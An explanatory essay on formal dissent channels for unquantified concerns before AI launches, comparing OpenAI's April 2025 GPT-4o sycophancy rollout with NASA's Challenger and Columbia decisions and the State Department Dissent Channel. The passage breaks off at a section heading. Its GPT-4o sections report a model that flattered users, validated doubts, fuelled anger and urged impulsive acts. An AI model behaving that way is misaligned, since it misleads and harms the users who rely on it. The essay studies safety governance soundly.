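# Formal dissent and escalation channels for unquantified concerns before an AI product launch

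## What is a formal dissent channel, and why might an AI launch need one?

A formal dissent channel is a procedure that lets members of an organisation record an objection to a decision and ask someone more senior to review it. The US State Department has run one since the early 1970s, and NASA and several regulators have their own versions. In an ordinary meeting, people can overrule an objection without writing down why. A dissent channel keeps a record of the disagreement, and stronger versions require someone to resolve it.

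Before an AI company releases a new or changed model, the model goes through a *launch review*, which consists of checks and a meeting to decide whether to release it. Most of the checks produce numbers. People who try the product by hand may still have an *unquantified concern*, a reasoned worry that no existing measurement confirms or refutes. If the scores are good and such a concern is the only reason not to launch, somebody has to decide how much it counts. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025, later judged that it had chosen wrongly, and published a detailed account of how it happened.

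### The GPT-4o update and its review

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The chatbot had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following spring. These were *routine updates*, changes to a released model that OpenAI does not present as a new model. To make one, engineers train the existing model further. The model writes answers, a mix of reward signals rates them for correctness, safety, whether users like them and so on, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The engineers test many small adjustments separately, merge them into one candidate and send it to review.

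OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller post-mortem of 2 May, lists four kinds of check. One is offline evaluation, which tests the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, without users, and scores its mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

OpenAI also runs spot checks, which it informally calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss. Experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to the candidate model and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that this involves judgement and taste.

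Safety evaluations were the only checks that OpenAI described as blocking. A *blocking criterion* is a condition a product must meet to launch, and these criteria mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how the model answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some tests for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block launches. It tested for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier of capability. It used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave, only for frontier models and risky new product features. A personality change in an eleven-month-old model would not obviously have called for either.

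Finally, OpenAI ran a small *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares aggregate results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the steps in this process standard practice and said such a review involves on the order of hundreds of signals. In hindsight, tests built around malicious users had little chance of catching a chatbot's flattery, because it harms ordinary users who come in good faith. The people doing the spot checks could have caught it, but OpenAI gave no indication that they had the power to stop the launch.

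### What the testers said, and why they lost

The April candidate was sycophantic, meaning that it sought approval at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. OpenAI later wrote that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to the company, some expert testers had indicated before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But the offline scores were good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and the A/B test measured whether people were pleased, so flattery could improve the results.

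OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective flags. It launched the update because of positive signals from users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful based on their intelligence and safety scores. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, and the return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the spot check. A member of that team told the reporters that it had found HH off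 because the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave over-the-top validation. Three employees said that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's version, the testers had a vague unease, which a manager might reasonably not have delayed a release over. In the newspaper's version, the team responsible for tone had identified the fault and was discussing it by name. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became a finding of the review, though this is a guess. OpenAI could then have counted it among the general discussions of sycophancy and still written that nobody had flagged the fault in testing. The newspaper's account rests on a few employees, most of them unnamed, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake. The difference between the accounts matters because "it feels off" is barely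 the start of an unquantified concern, which in the full sense names a behaviour and gives a reason to worry about it.

The accounts agree that the testers' view reached the people who decided. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. "Overrule" may be too strong, since the vibe checks had not produced a formal decision. Because the testers had already been heard, a better way to submit concerns would have changed little. They had no way to make the decision-makers answer a specific objection, and no one more senior to take it to.

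There was some case for the decision at the time. Lambert points out that odd-feeling models are common in this work and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. If every such feeling stopped a release, few releases would happen. A rule that let testers block any release would have stopped HH, but presumably a number of harmless updates too.

### Rollout, rollback and promises

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The company watched the early signals for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.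 The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 April that free users had the old version again and paying users would get it later that day.

The mistake lasted less than a week, but a quick rollback may not remove the need for objections before launch. OpenAI restored an update from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had the fault, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Once a flawed version has become the baseline, undoing it means giving up the gains that came with it, and the argument for keeping it grows stronger with every improvement built on top. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases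 of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use too briefly to account for most of them, but they show how serious the effects of a chatbot's manner can be. The matter is still before the courts, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits by eight state attorneys general that cite both sycophancy and warnings from insiders.

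In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more user testing and broader evaluations. It did not mention the testers. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, weighing both qualitative and quantitative signals. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, and would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

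That list combines two different remedies, a sycophancy evaluation and a promise to block launches on qualitative signals. The evaluation turns one unquantified concern into a number, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main takeaway was the urgent need for such tests. (Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022.) But a sycophancy evaluation addresses the failure that has already happened. The next odd behaviour will also appear before anyone has a test for it, as OpenAI conceded when it wrote that its evaluations would not catch everything. Only the promise to block on qualitative signals helps in that case, and it is harder to put in place than a test because it depends on how people treat one another's judgement.

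### Flags, dissents, holds and vetoes

In April 2025 the testers raised a *flag*, an informal report that something seems wrong, which nobody is obliged to respond to. Flags are easy to raise, and an organisation wants plenty of them. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it, which is how a flag ordinarily works. Whether anything comes of a flag depends on who happens to read it and how busy they are.

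A *formal dissent* is a recorded objection to a decision, whose author asks someone at a higher level to review the objection and decide. Suppose a member of Model Behavior had written, on 23 April, that HH flattered users in a way the Model Spec discourages, that the A/B test could not detect this, and that a named executive should decide whether the launch went ahead. The executive would then have had a definite claim to accept or reject, even though the evidence would have been no better than before.

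A formal dissent needs someone with a duty to rule on it, so putting an objection in writing is not enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that around 2020, OpenAI's staff argued in memos and on Slack over whether Replika, an app for creating AI companions, should keep using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had tested the model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, so the informal argument may well have had an effect. But nothing in the account suggests that anyone had a duty to rule on it.

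*Escalation* means passing an unresolved objection to someone with more authority. It assumes that people have already tried to settle the matter at a lower level. They also need to know in advance whom to approach, because an objector who has to find out will often give up or go to a friend instead.

A dissent channel also needs a rule for what happens to the launch while an objection is considered. A *veto* is the power to block a decision permanently, whatever others think. A *hold* only pauses the decision, and the pause ends at a set time unless a decision-maker extends it. If a tester had been able to place a three-day hold on HH, the update would have gone out the following week unless someone senior had reviewed the objection and chosen to extend the hold. It is fairer to expect someone with no measurements to be right that the product deserves another look than to be right about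 the product itself, as a veto would require.

A decision-maker who hears an objection and proceeds anyway may do so through a *reasoned override*, which requires written reasons and a named person responsible. OpenAI overrode its testers and published its reasons a week later under the company's name, without naming an individual. Neither OpenAI's post nor the newspaper's account mentions a written justification from before the launch. A reasoned override does not guarantee a better decision, but it requires someone to write and sign a sentence such as "users like it, and I judge that this outweighs the testers' doubts", which some people would hesitate to do.

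Blocking criteria come before all of these. The organisation sets them in advance for dangers it can already specify, and dissent covers any concerns the criteria leave out.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

People often confuse dissent with whistleblowing, but the two need different procedures. A whistleblower alleges wrongdoing (fraud, a breach of law, a deception) to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector, a regulator or the press, while a dissenter disputes a judgement and takes the matter up the chain to somebody who can change the decision. The testers who disliked HH were disputing a judgement, not accusing anyone of misconduct. An outside investigator could have established whether OpenAI had broken a rule, but could hardly have settled whether the model's tone was bad enough to delay its launch.

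The State Department learned from experience to separate policy dissent from reports of misconduct. Its Dissent Channel grew out of disputes over the Vietnam War, and some of the early messages reported waste, fraud and abuse. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, describe how those reports moved elsewhere once the department had an Office of Inspector General, from 1986, and Congress had passed laws to protect whistleblowers. The channel now takes only dissent on foreign policy and how the department carries it out. It is also internal by design, and the first instructions, in November 1971, stressed that dissent should remain in-house, at least to begin with.

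If managers suppress an objection, or tell the public that no one raised it, the dispute is no longer only about judgement, and the objector may have a complaint to take to an inspector.

### Reporting a dissent and resolving it

The same department's history shows the difference between a channel that carries an objection upward and one that requires someone to decide on it. In February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The rule did not specify who could dissent, to whom, or how the policy process should respond. When fuller instructions followed in November, the chairperson of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that they still did not require the department to act on the dissents it received. The Open Forum wanted an office to distribute dissents to senior officials and respond to their recommendations.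 In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) rule entitles dissenters to "serious, high-level review and response". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, the department has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, which may be no. Staff sent almost nine messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. Berndt and Holzer maintain that the messages have influenced policy, often by feeding into a later review, while acknowledging that others dismiss the channel as a public relations tool. Both worked for the department, and Holzer oversaw the channel. Outsiders have no good way to check their claim because recent messages remain classified.

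A lesser-known rule in the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual goes further by requiring the official who decides on a proposal to also rule on any unresolved objection from another office. Other offices with an interest in a proposal must clear it before it can proceed. If two offices disagree and cannot settle the matter informally, the office behind the proposal must take it to an authority superior to both for a final decision, and must show that authority the other office's memorandum. The dissenting office may also put its case in person. The rule covers only disagreements between offices, so a similar rule at an AI company would not help a lone tester whose own team leader was content with the model.

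For a product launch, the two arrangements differ mostly in timing. The Dissent Channel's timetable for a considered reply is sixty working days, or twelve weeks. HH went from first rollout to rollback in under six days, so a reply on that timetable would have reached the testers well after the public's reaction had settled the question.

### What OpenAI's promise left open

OpenAI's commitment of 2 May, like the State Department's rule of February 1971, accepts that a certain kind of objection may count but doesn't specify a procedure. A "qualitative signal" could be one tester's doubt or the settled view of a whole team. A strict reading of the commitment to block launches on such signals gives every tester a veto, while a loose reading lets managers go on weighing the testers' views as they did in April.

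OpenAI's post does not specify who may object. It mentions expert testers and spot checks, which covers experienced model designers, but a safety researcher or an engineer on the memory feature might also have concerns and could not tell from the post whether these would count as a signal. OpenAI also did not name the person who must answer an objection. Explicit approval of model behaviour implies an approver, but if that person is also responsible for the release date or the number of returning users, they have a reason to reject the objection. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was still asking who had been accountable for authorising the April release and what threshold the update had to meet. It also noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

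There was no deadline either. An objection without one can lapse simply because the launch date arrives first, and nobody need ever reject it.

OpenAI also did not specify that objections be recorded. Three employees told the newspaper they remembered a Slack channel about sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote in its post that no tester had explicitly flagged the problem. With a dated record of the objection and the answer to it, OpenAI would have known which account was right.

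## Why do organisations discount concerns that come without numbers?

Anyone in a launch meeting can compare a score with a threshold, whatever they think of the person reporting it, but to act on a worry without a score they have to trust somebody's judgement. OpenAI's managers have preferred the score, and so have many others. NASA twice went ahead despite engineers' unmeasured doubts, and each time lost a Space Shuttle and its crew of seven. The inquiries collected enough testimony and e-mail to show, almost hour by hour, how those doubts were discounted.

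### Challenger and the burden of proof

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap. If the ring moved too slowly, hot gas got past it. Engineers called this blow-by and could detect it from soot on boosters recovered after a flight. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the launch pad would be at about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

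Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained the danger to NASA by telephone that evening. According to his testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it. Pushing a cold ring into the gap would be like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The ring would take longer to seal, and if it took more than about 170 milliseconds, the joint became less likely to seal at all. He also had physical evidence from the 53-degree flight in January 1985, after which he had inspected the boosters and seen grease between the rings that was black as coal.

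When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Somebody pointed out that another flight had shown blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on the cold flight had been much worse, but a comparison of two flights was weak evidence.

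Thiokol nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that it might ground the Shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them and Boisjoly showed photographs, but both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

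Lund later told the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. When evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case loses. The same data would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had been asked to show that the seals would hold rather than that they would fail. Better engineering could not have proved that they would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on Challenger, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly was describing a higher risk, which nobody can prove in the way Lund thought he had to.

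NASA's managers did have evidence of their own. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, although the tests used a rig rather than an actual joint. Thiokol had cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of O-rings and found that the rings still sealed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, who argued for delay, told the Rogers Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", although they pointed in the wrong direction. The 53°F limit was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and McDonald could see why NASA disputed it, but not why NASA would fly below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. Mulloy took that limit to apply to the bulk of the propellant, which barely cools overnight.

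Senior managers also heard little or nothing of the objection. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to take it to the next level of management. Mulloy telephoned the Shuttle programme manager late that night about bad weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings because he regarded that issue as resolved. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching, but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. The launch director heard nothing about the objection and testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

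### Columbia and the "mandatory need"

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's staff and contractors had made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which only the military could take. The first came from the analysts who had spotted the strike, and another from a contractor's manager on behalf of worried staff. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the Shuttle's heat protection and co-chair of the team studying the strike, then e-mailed his own division: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He warned that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

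On 21 January a NASA manager telephoned the Defense Department to ask how to get such pictures. The next morning another manager asked the department to start planning for them, and the military began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about the request and asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None knew of one, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but the CAIB found that she never asked the team.

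The team heard that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the CAIB later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted pictures because they could not tell how bad the damage was, but to get pictures they had to show that it was bad. They concluded that they could not meet the standard. The next day a colleague in Mission Control offered Rocha another way to get the pictures. He declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

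The team did have one alarming number. Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, gave a depth greater than the tile's thickness. That suggested the heat of re-entry might burn through the aluminium underneath. The engineers set the result aside because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. But those tests had used debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Nobody knew whether the formula would overestimate or underestimate the damage at 400 times its tested range, or by how much.

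On 24 January the team reported that its limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and stressed the uncertainties. The manager who relayed this to Ham's meeting an hour later mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham summed up that there would be no burn-through, only repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the foam did not appear in the minutes. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February after hot gas entered through the wing's leading edge, which the team had analysed only briefly.

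### Who had to bring data

Managers did not ask for numbers from those who thought the foam harmless. Ham and her colleagues relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, who told them that any damage would be a maintenance matter and that pictures were unnecessary. His expertise did not cover the leading edge, which was made of a different material. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote a book on the Challenger launch and later worked for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, notes in *Changing NASA* that managers in both accidents insisted on quantitative data, which made the engineers' concerns insufficient. She adds that in Columbia's case the managers' own view of the risk rested on one influential person's opinion.

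Diane Vaughan attributes the imbalance to the "normalization of deviance". The Shuttle's design allowed neither damaged O-rings nor foam strikes. Each time a flight came home with such damage, engineers examined it, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and approved the next flight. After some years, the damage counted as a sign that the Shuttle was working as expected. A manager who dismissed a new worry could therefore point to many earlier approvals, and the engineer who raised it had to overturn them.

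Vaughan also warns against judging with hindsight. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so the fatal anomalies did not stand out then as they do now. Engineers had helped to write the approvals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described both engineers and managers as overconfident.

Schedules gave managers another reason to want proof. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver counting down to that date. According to the CAIB, most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned its effect on the next mission.

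### Why people stop pressing

Someone who expects a demand for proof may decide not to speak. After NASA turned down the request for pictures, Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He cited NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the CAIB that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

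At the end of the Challenger call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody answered. Boisjoly, who was listening, believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had already done all he could. Robert Ebeling, who had called the engineers together that afternoon, did not confront the managers either. Ten years later, according to the Online Ethics Center, he said he should have done more. Rocha kept quiet because he deferred to rank, and Boisjoly because he saw no point in repeating himself. An open invitation to object would not have removed either reason.

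A survey of NASA's staff a year after the Columbia accident suggests a wider pattern. For its *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004), the consultancy BST asked all employees about safety and compared their answers with those from 222 other organisations. NASA ranked above the 90th percentile on willingness to speak up to a co-worker, but only at the 62nd on communicating safety concerns upward. Managers and other staff gave upward communication almost identical scores, so managers were aware of the weakness. Rocha's e-mail, which a colleague read but his superiors did not, fits this pattern.

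A score at the 62nd percentile is still better than most organisations' scores, and the survey did not show what people had kept to themselves. Only 45 per cent of NASA's federal employees replied. BST noticed that the few respondents who would not name their unit gave lower scores on every scale, and inferred that they might fear the consequences of answering honestly. Others with the same fear may not have replied at all, in which case the survey overstates how open NASA was.

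### The case for discounting

Objections are easy to make, and in an organisation with thousands of experts, someone will be uneasy about almost any launch. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on Shuttle launches because of O-ring damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, waived it for six consecutive flights, and all six returned safely. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, might have attributed this to luck, but Mulloy would have seen it as evidence that the warning was wrong.

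The famous cases cannot settle how often such warnings are right, because investigators looked for objectors after the Shuttles were lost, and nobody holds a similar inquiry when a launch goes well despite an engineer's fears. The investigators' reports show that objections can precede a disaster, but a manager needs to know what proportion of objections are right. The real proportion at NASA is unknown, but invented figures show how low it could be. Suppose that 10 launches in 1,000 end in disaster, and that an expert objects before all 10 of them and before 30 per cent of the safe launches, which is another 297. Then only 10 of the 307 objections, or about 3 per cent, are right, even though there was a warning before every disaster. An objection would still triple the estimated risk, from 1 per cent to 3. That might well be enough to delay a flight with seven people aboard, but perhaps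 not to delay something that is easy to reverse.

The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia were also wrong about a good deal. They worried mainly about the seal on the landing-gear door. Others simulated a landing with two flat tyres. By 26 January Rocha himself had accepted that Columbia could land safely. The next day several colleagues told their manager that they agreed, although most of the engineers still wanted the pictures. If Ham had deferred to their opinion on safety, she would still have concluded that Columbia could land safely.

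Seven members of the group that checked NASA's repairs to its programme after the Columbia accident wrote that "opinion, no matter how well informed, cannot replace objective evidence" (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). They were criticising NASA's leaders, whom they accused of "smugness substituting for knowledge", rather than defending the people who asked Boisjoly for numbers. They had watched rank and force of personality settle questions that facts should have settled, and they wrote that after the accident "more people were talking, but not many more were listening". In the same paragraph as the remark about evidence, they wrote that analytical models cannot replace engineering judgement and conscience.

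On that reading, the rule applies to Schomburg's reassurance as much as to Rocha's fear, and it protects junior staff, who have little besides evidence to set against a senior manager's confidence. It does not settle what to do when neither side has evidence yet. Crippen and colleagues wanted NASA to quantify risk "even if imperfectly", but acknowledged that spaceflight data are often scarce or missing and that analysts must then rely on assumptions.

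### Buying a measurement

The best response to a well-reasoned but unmeasured concern may be to fund the measurement. Boisjoly could explain how cold would slow the seal and had seen soot that fitted the explanation, but he lacked results from a test he had been seeking for months. Rocha was asking for a measurement, a photograph of the wing. Taking a photograph commits an organisation to much less than cancelling a flight, so it should require less proof. By asking for a "mandatory need", NASA set the standard for photographing the wing almost as high as the standard for declaring an emergency.

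Ham had reasons to doubt that the pictures were worth taking. Columbia would have to turn to show its wing, which would interrupt the scientific experiments, and earlier pictures had not been very good. According to notes that the CAIB obtained, she also said that nothing could be done about any damage they revealed. If true, that would be reason enough to refuse, because information that cannot change a decision is of no use to the person making it. But the CAIB found no evidence that anyone had asked how sharp the pictures would be or what they would cost before Ham's team turned them down, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could do. It remains unclear whether the pictures would have saved the crew, as Furniss, a journalist who covered the inquiry, reported at the time.

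There was no time to run Boisjoly's test the day before the Challenger launch, and demanding data that nobody has time to collect amounts to a refusal. NASA could have delayed the launch instead. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day, when the air would be warmer. A few hours' delay would not have shown how the seals behaved at 26°F, but the Shuttle might not have had to fly at that temperature.

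A measurement can also mislead if the instrument is wrong for the question. Crater was built for small debris, and OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. An organisation cannot afford to investigate every doubt, but it can ask each objector what they think might go wrong, why, and what observation would change their mind. Boisjoly and Rocha each had answers to all three questions before the flight they were worried about ended. Someone who can say only that a product feels off may still be right, but needs help working out what to measure.

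## How does NASA's formal dissent process work?

After the loss of Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) asked NASA to take decisions about technical limits away from the people who had launch dates to meet. Its recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements, decide every waiver (permission not to meet a requirement), and look for hazards systematically throughout the Shuttle's life. Under the old arrangement, the manager of the Shuttle's boosters had himself waived the launch constraint on their O-rings.

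NASA responded by creating *technical authorities*, people or offices independent of a project's budget and schedule who are responsible for technical standards and judge exceptions to them. It also set up a formal dissent process for everyone who works on a project, citing both Shuttle accidents as the reason. NASA (2007) included both in NPR 7120.5D, the rules for spaceflight projects it issued that March.

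### What a technical authority can do

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a set of seminar slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes the early history. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) wanted something like the US Navy's submarine safety programme, with a new authority that NASA headquarters funded directly and that had no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first set up a system of warrants, whose holders were meant to be independent of the projects they judged. It later moved to an arrangement closer to Goddard's own. Goddard's engineers belong to an engineering department that lends them to projects, so they could already take a concern to superiors outside the project. Other centres were organised around large programmes such as the Shuttle, and people doubted that a concern would get any further there if those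 running the programme did not share it.

All NASA spaceflight projects now come under three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. The Administrator delegates this authority through senior officials, such as the chief engineer, to named people at each centre. NASA pays these people from outside the project's budget, and managers at their centre, not the project, sign their performance appraisals. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from around 2007, give the principle behind this as "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

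A technical authority has the most power when a project wants an exception to a NASA requirement. The FAQs use the example of a pressure tank, for which NASA sets a minimum safety factor (how much stronger than necessary the tank must be). If a project team is nervous about a new type of tank, it may set a higher factor, and may later drop the extra margin without outside approval. To go below NASA's minimum, it needs a technical authority's approval. The authority's decision is binding, and the project manager can accept it, withdraw the request or appeal through the dissent process.

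The latest version of NASA's spaceflight rules (NASA, 2024) also requires technical authorities to agree formally before a project accepts a remaining risk to safety or to the mission's success. If the risk is to people, those exposed to it must consent, either themselves or through a spokesperson, and the manager must formally accept it. OpenAI did not describe anyone in its launch review who played a similar role for ChatGPT's users.

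On other matters the technical authority can only advise. NASA's FAQs describe the authority's status there as "a bit fuzzy but boils down to access", meaning a seat on the project's boards and direct access to senior engineers. The project manager remains responsible for safety, cost, schedule and the outcome. While a dissent awaits a decision, the manager may "proceed at risk" after telling the next level up in both chains of command, even if a technical authority raised the dissent. A dissent therefore does not stop a launch by itself. NASA kept a separate emergency power for that, which in 2007 let its chief of safety suspend any operation that posed an unacceptable risk.

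A project manager has to agree to the appointment of the project's engineering technical authority, which limits that authority's independence from the project it checks.

### Raising a dissent

NASA's governance handbook (2020) gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The second choice is for disagreements over preference. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, from around 2007, list "I disagree but I can live with it" among remarks that do not amount to a dissent. Someone who disagrees but does not raise a dissent has in effect promised full support, so the silence at the end of the Challenger call would now count as agreement to go along with the decision.

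A dissent can concern anything from safety to accounting. To begin one, the dissenter must specifically ask for the objection to be recorded and ruled on. According to the FAQs, it is the dissenter's "personal decision" whether the matter is important enough, so a manager cannot refuse a dissent as trivial. NASA expects dissenters to be competent in the subject and, normally, to have spoken up while the team was still deliberating.

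At Goddard, a dissenter goes to a technical authority. Hyde and colleagues expect technical authorities to seek out people who disagree before anyone has filed a dissent, help the project manager understand their reasoning, and try to settle the matter within the project. If that fails and the person files a dissent, the technical authority guides them through the process and makes sure the necessary data are ready in time. Goddard does not permit retribution against dissenters.

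The two sides then write a joint statement that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely consequences, and what each side recommends. A representative of each view approves the text before it goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. NASA's FAQs explain that writing a dispute down tends to make it less personal and sometimes settles it immediately. If it doesn't, the next manager gets an efficient account of the dispute. The notice allows the more senior manager to step in and prepares them for a possible appeal.

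In both Shuttle accidents, engineers' objections became weaker as other people relayed them to higher management. An engineer who has to approve the written account of the dissent can reject wording that plays down or omits the concern.

Both sides present their case together to the next manager up. In urgent cases they can do this orally, with every affected organisation represented, and complete the paperwork afterwards. The manager documents the decision in the project's record and gives it to the dissenter and the managers who were notified of the dispute. A dissenter unhappy with the decision, or with how the manager reached it, can appeal level by level as far as the Administrator. Under NASA's handbook, anyone who overrules a lower level's decision, or rejects a dissent under appeal, must also explain that decision to the person who raised the issue and to those higher up. The written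 decision and the explanation together come close to a reasoned override.

The director of a NASA centre may also request an expedited hearing at any level, including the Administrator's, but a dissenter cannot insist on one. NASA wants reviews to be "timely" but sets no deadline. Because a manager may proceed at risk, a launch could happen before anyone rules on an objection to it. That may seldom matter for a spacecraft that takes years to build, since most disputes will arise long before launch. But at the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a ruling with no deadline could easily come too late.

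### A new name and an uncertain status

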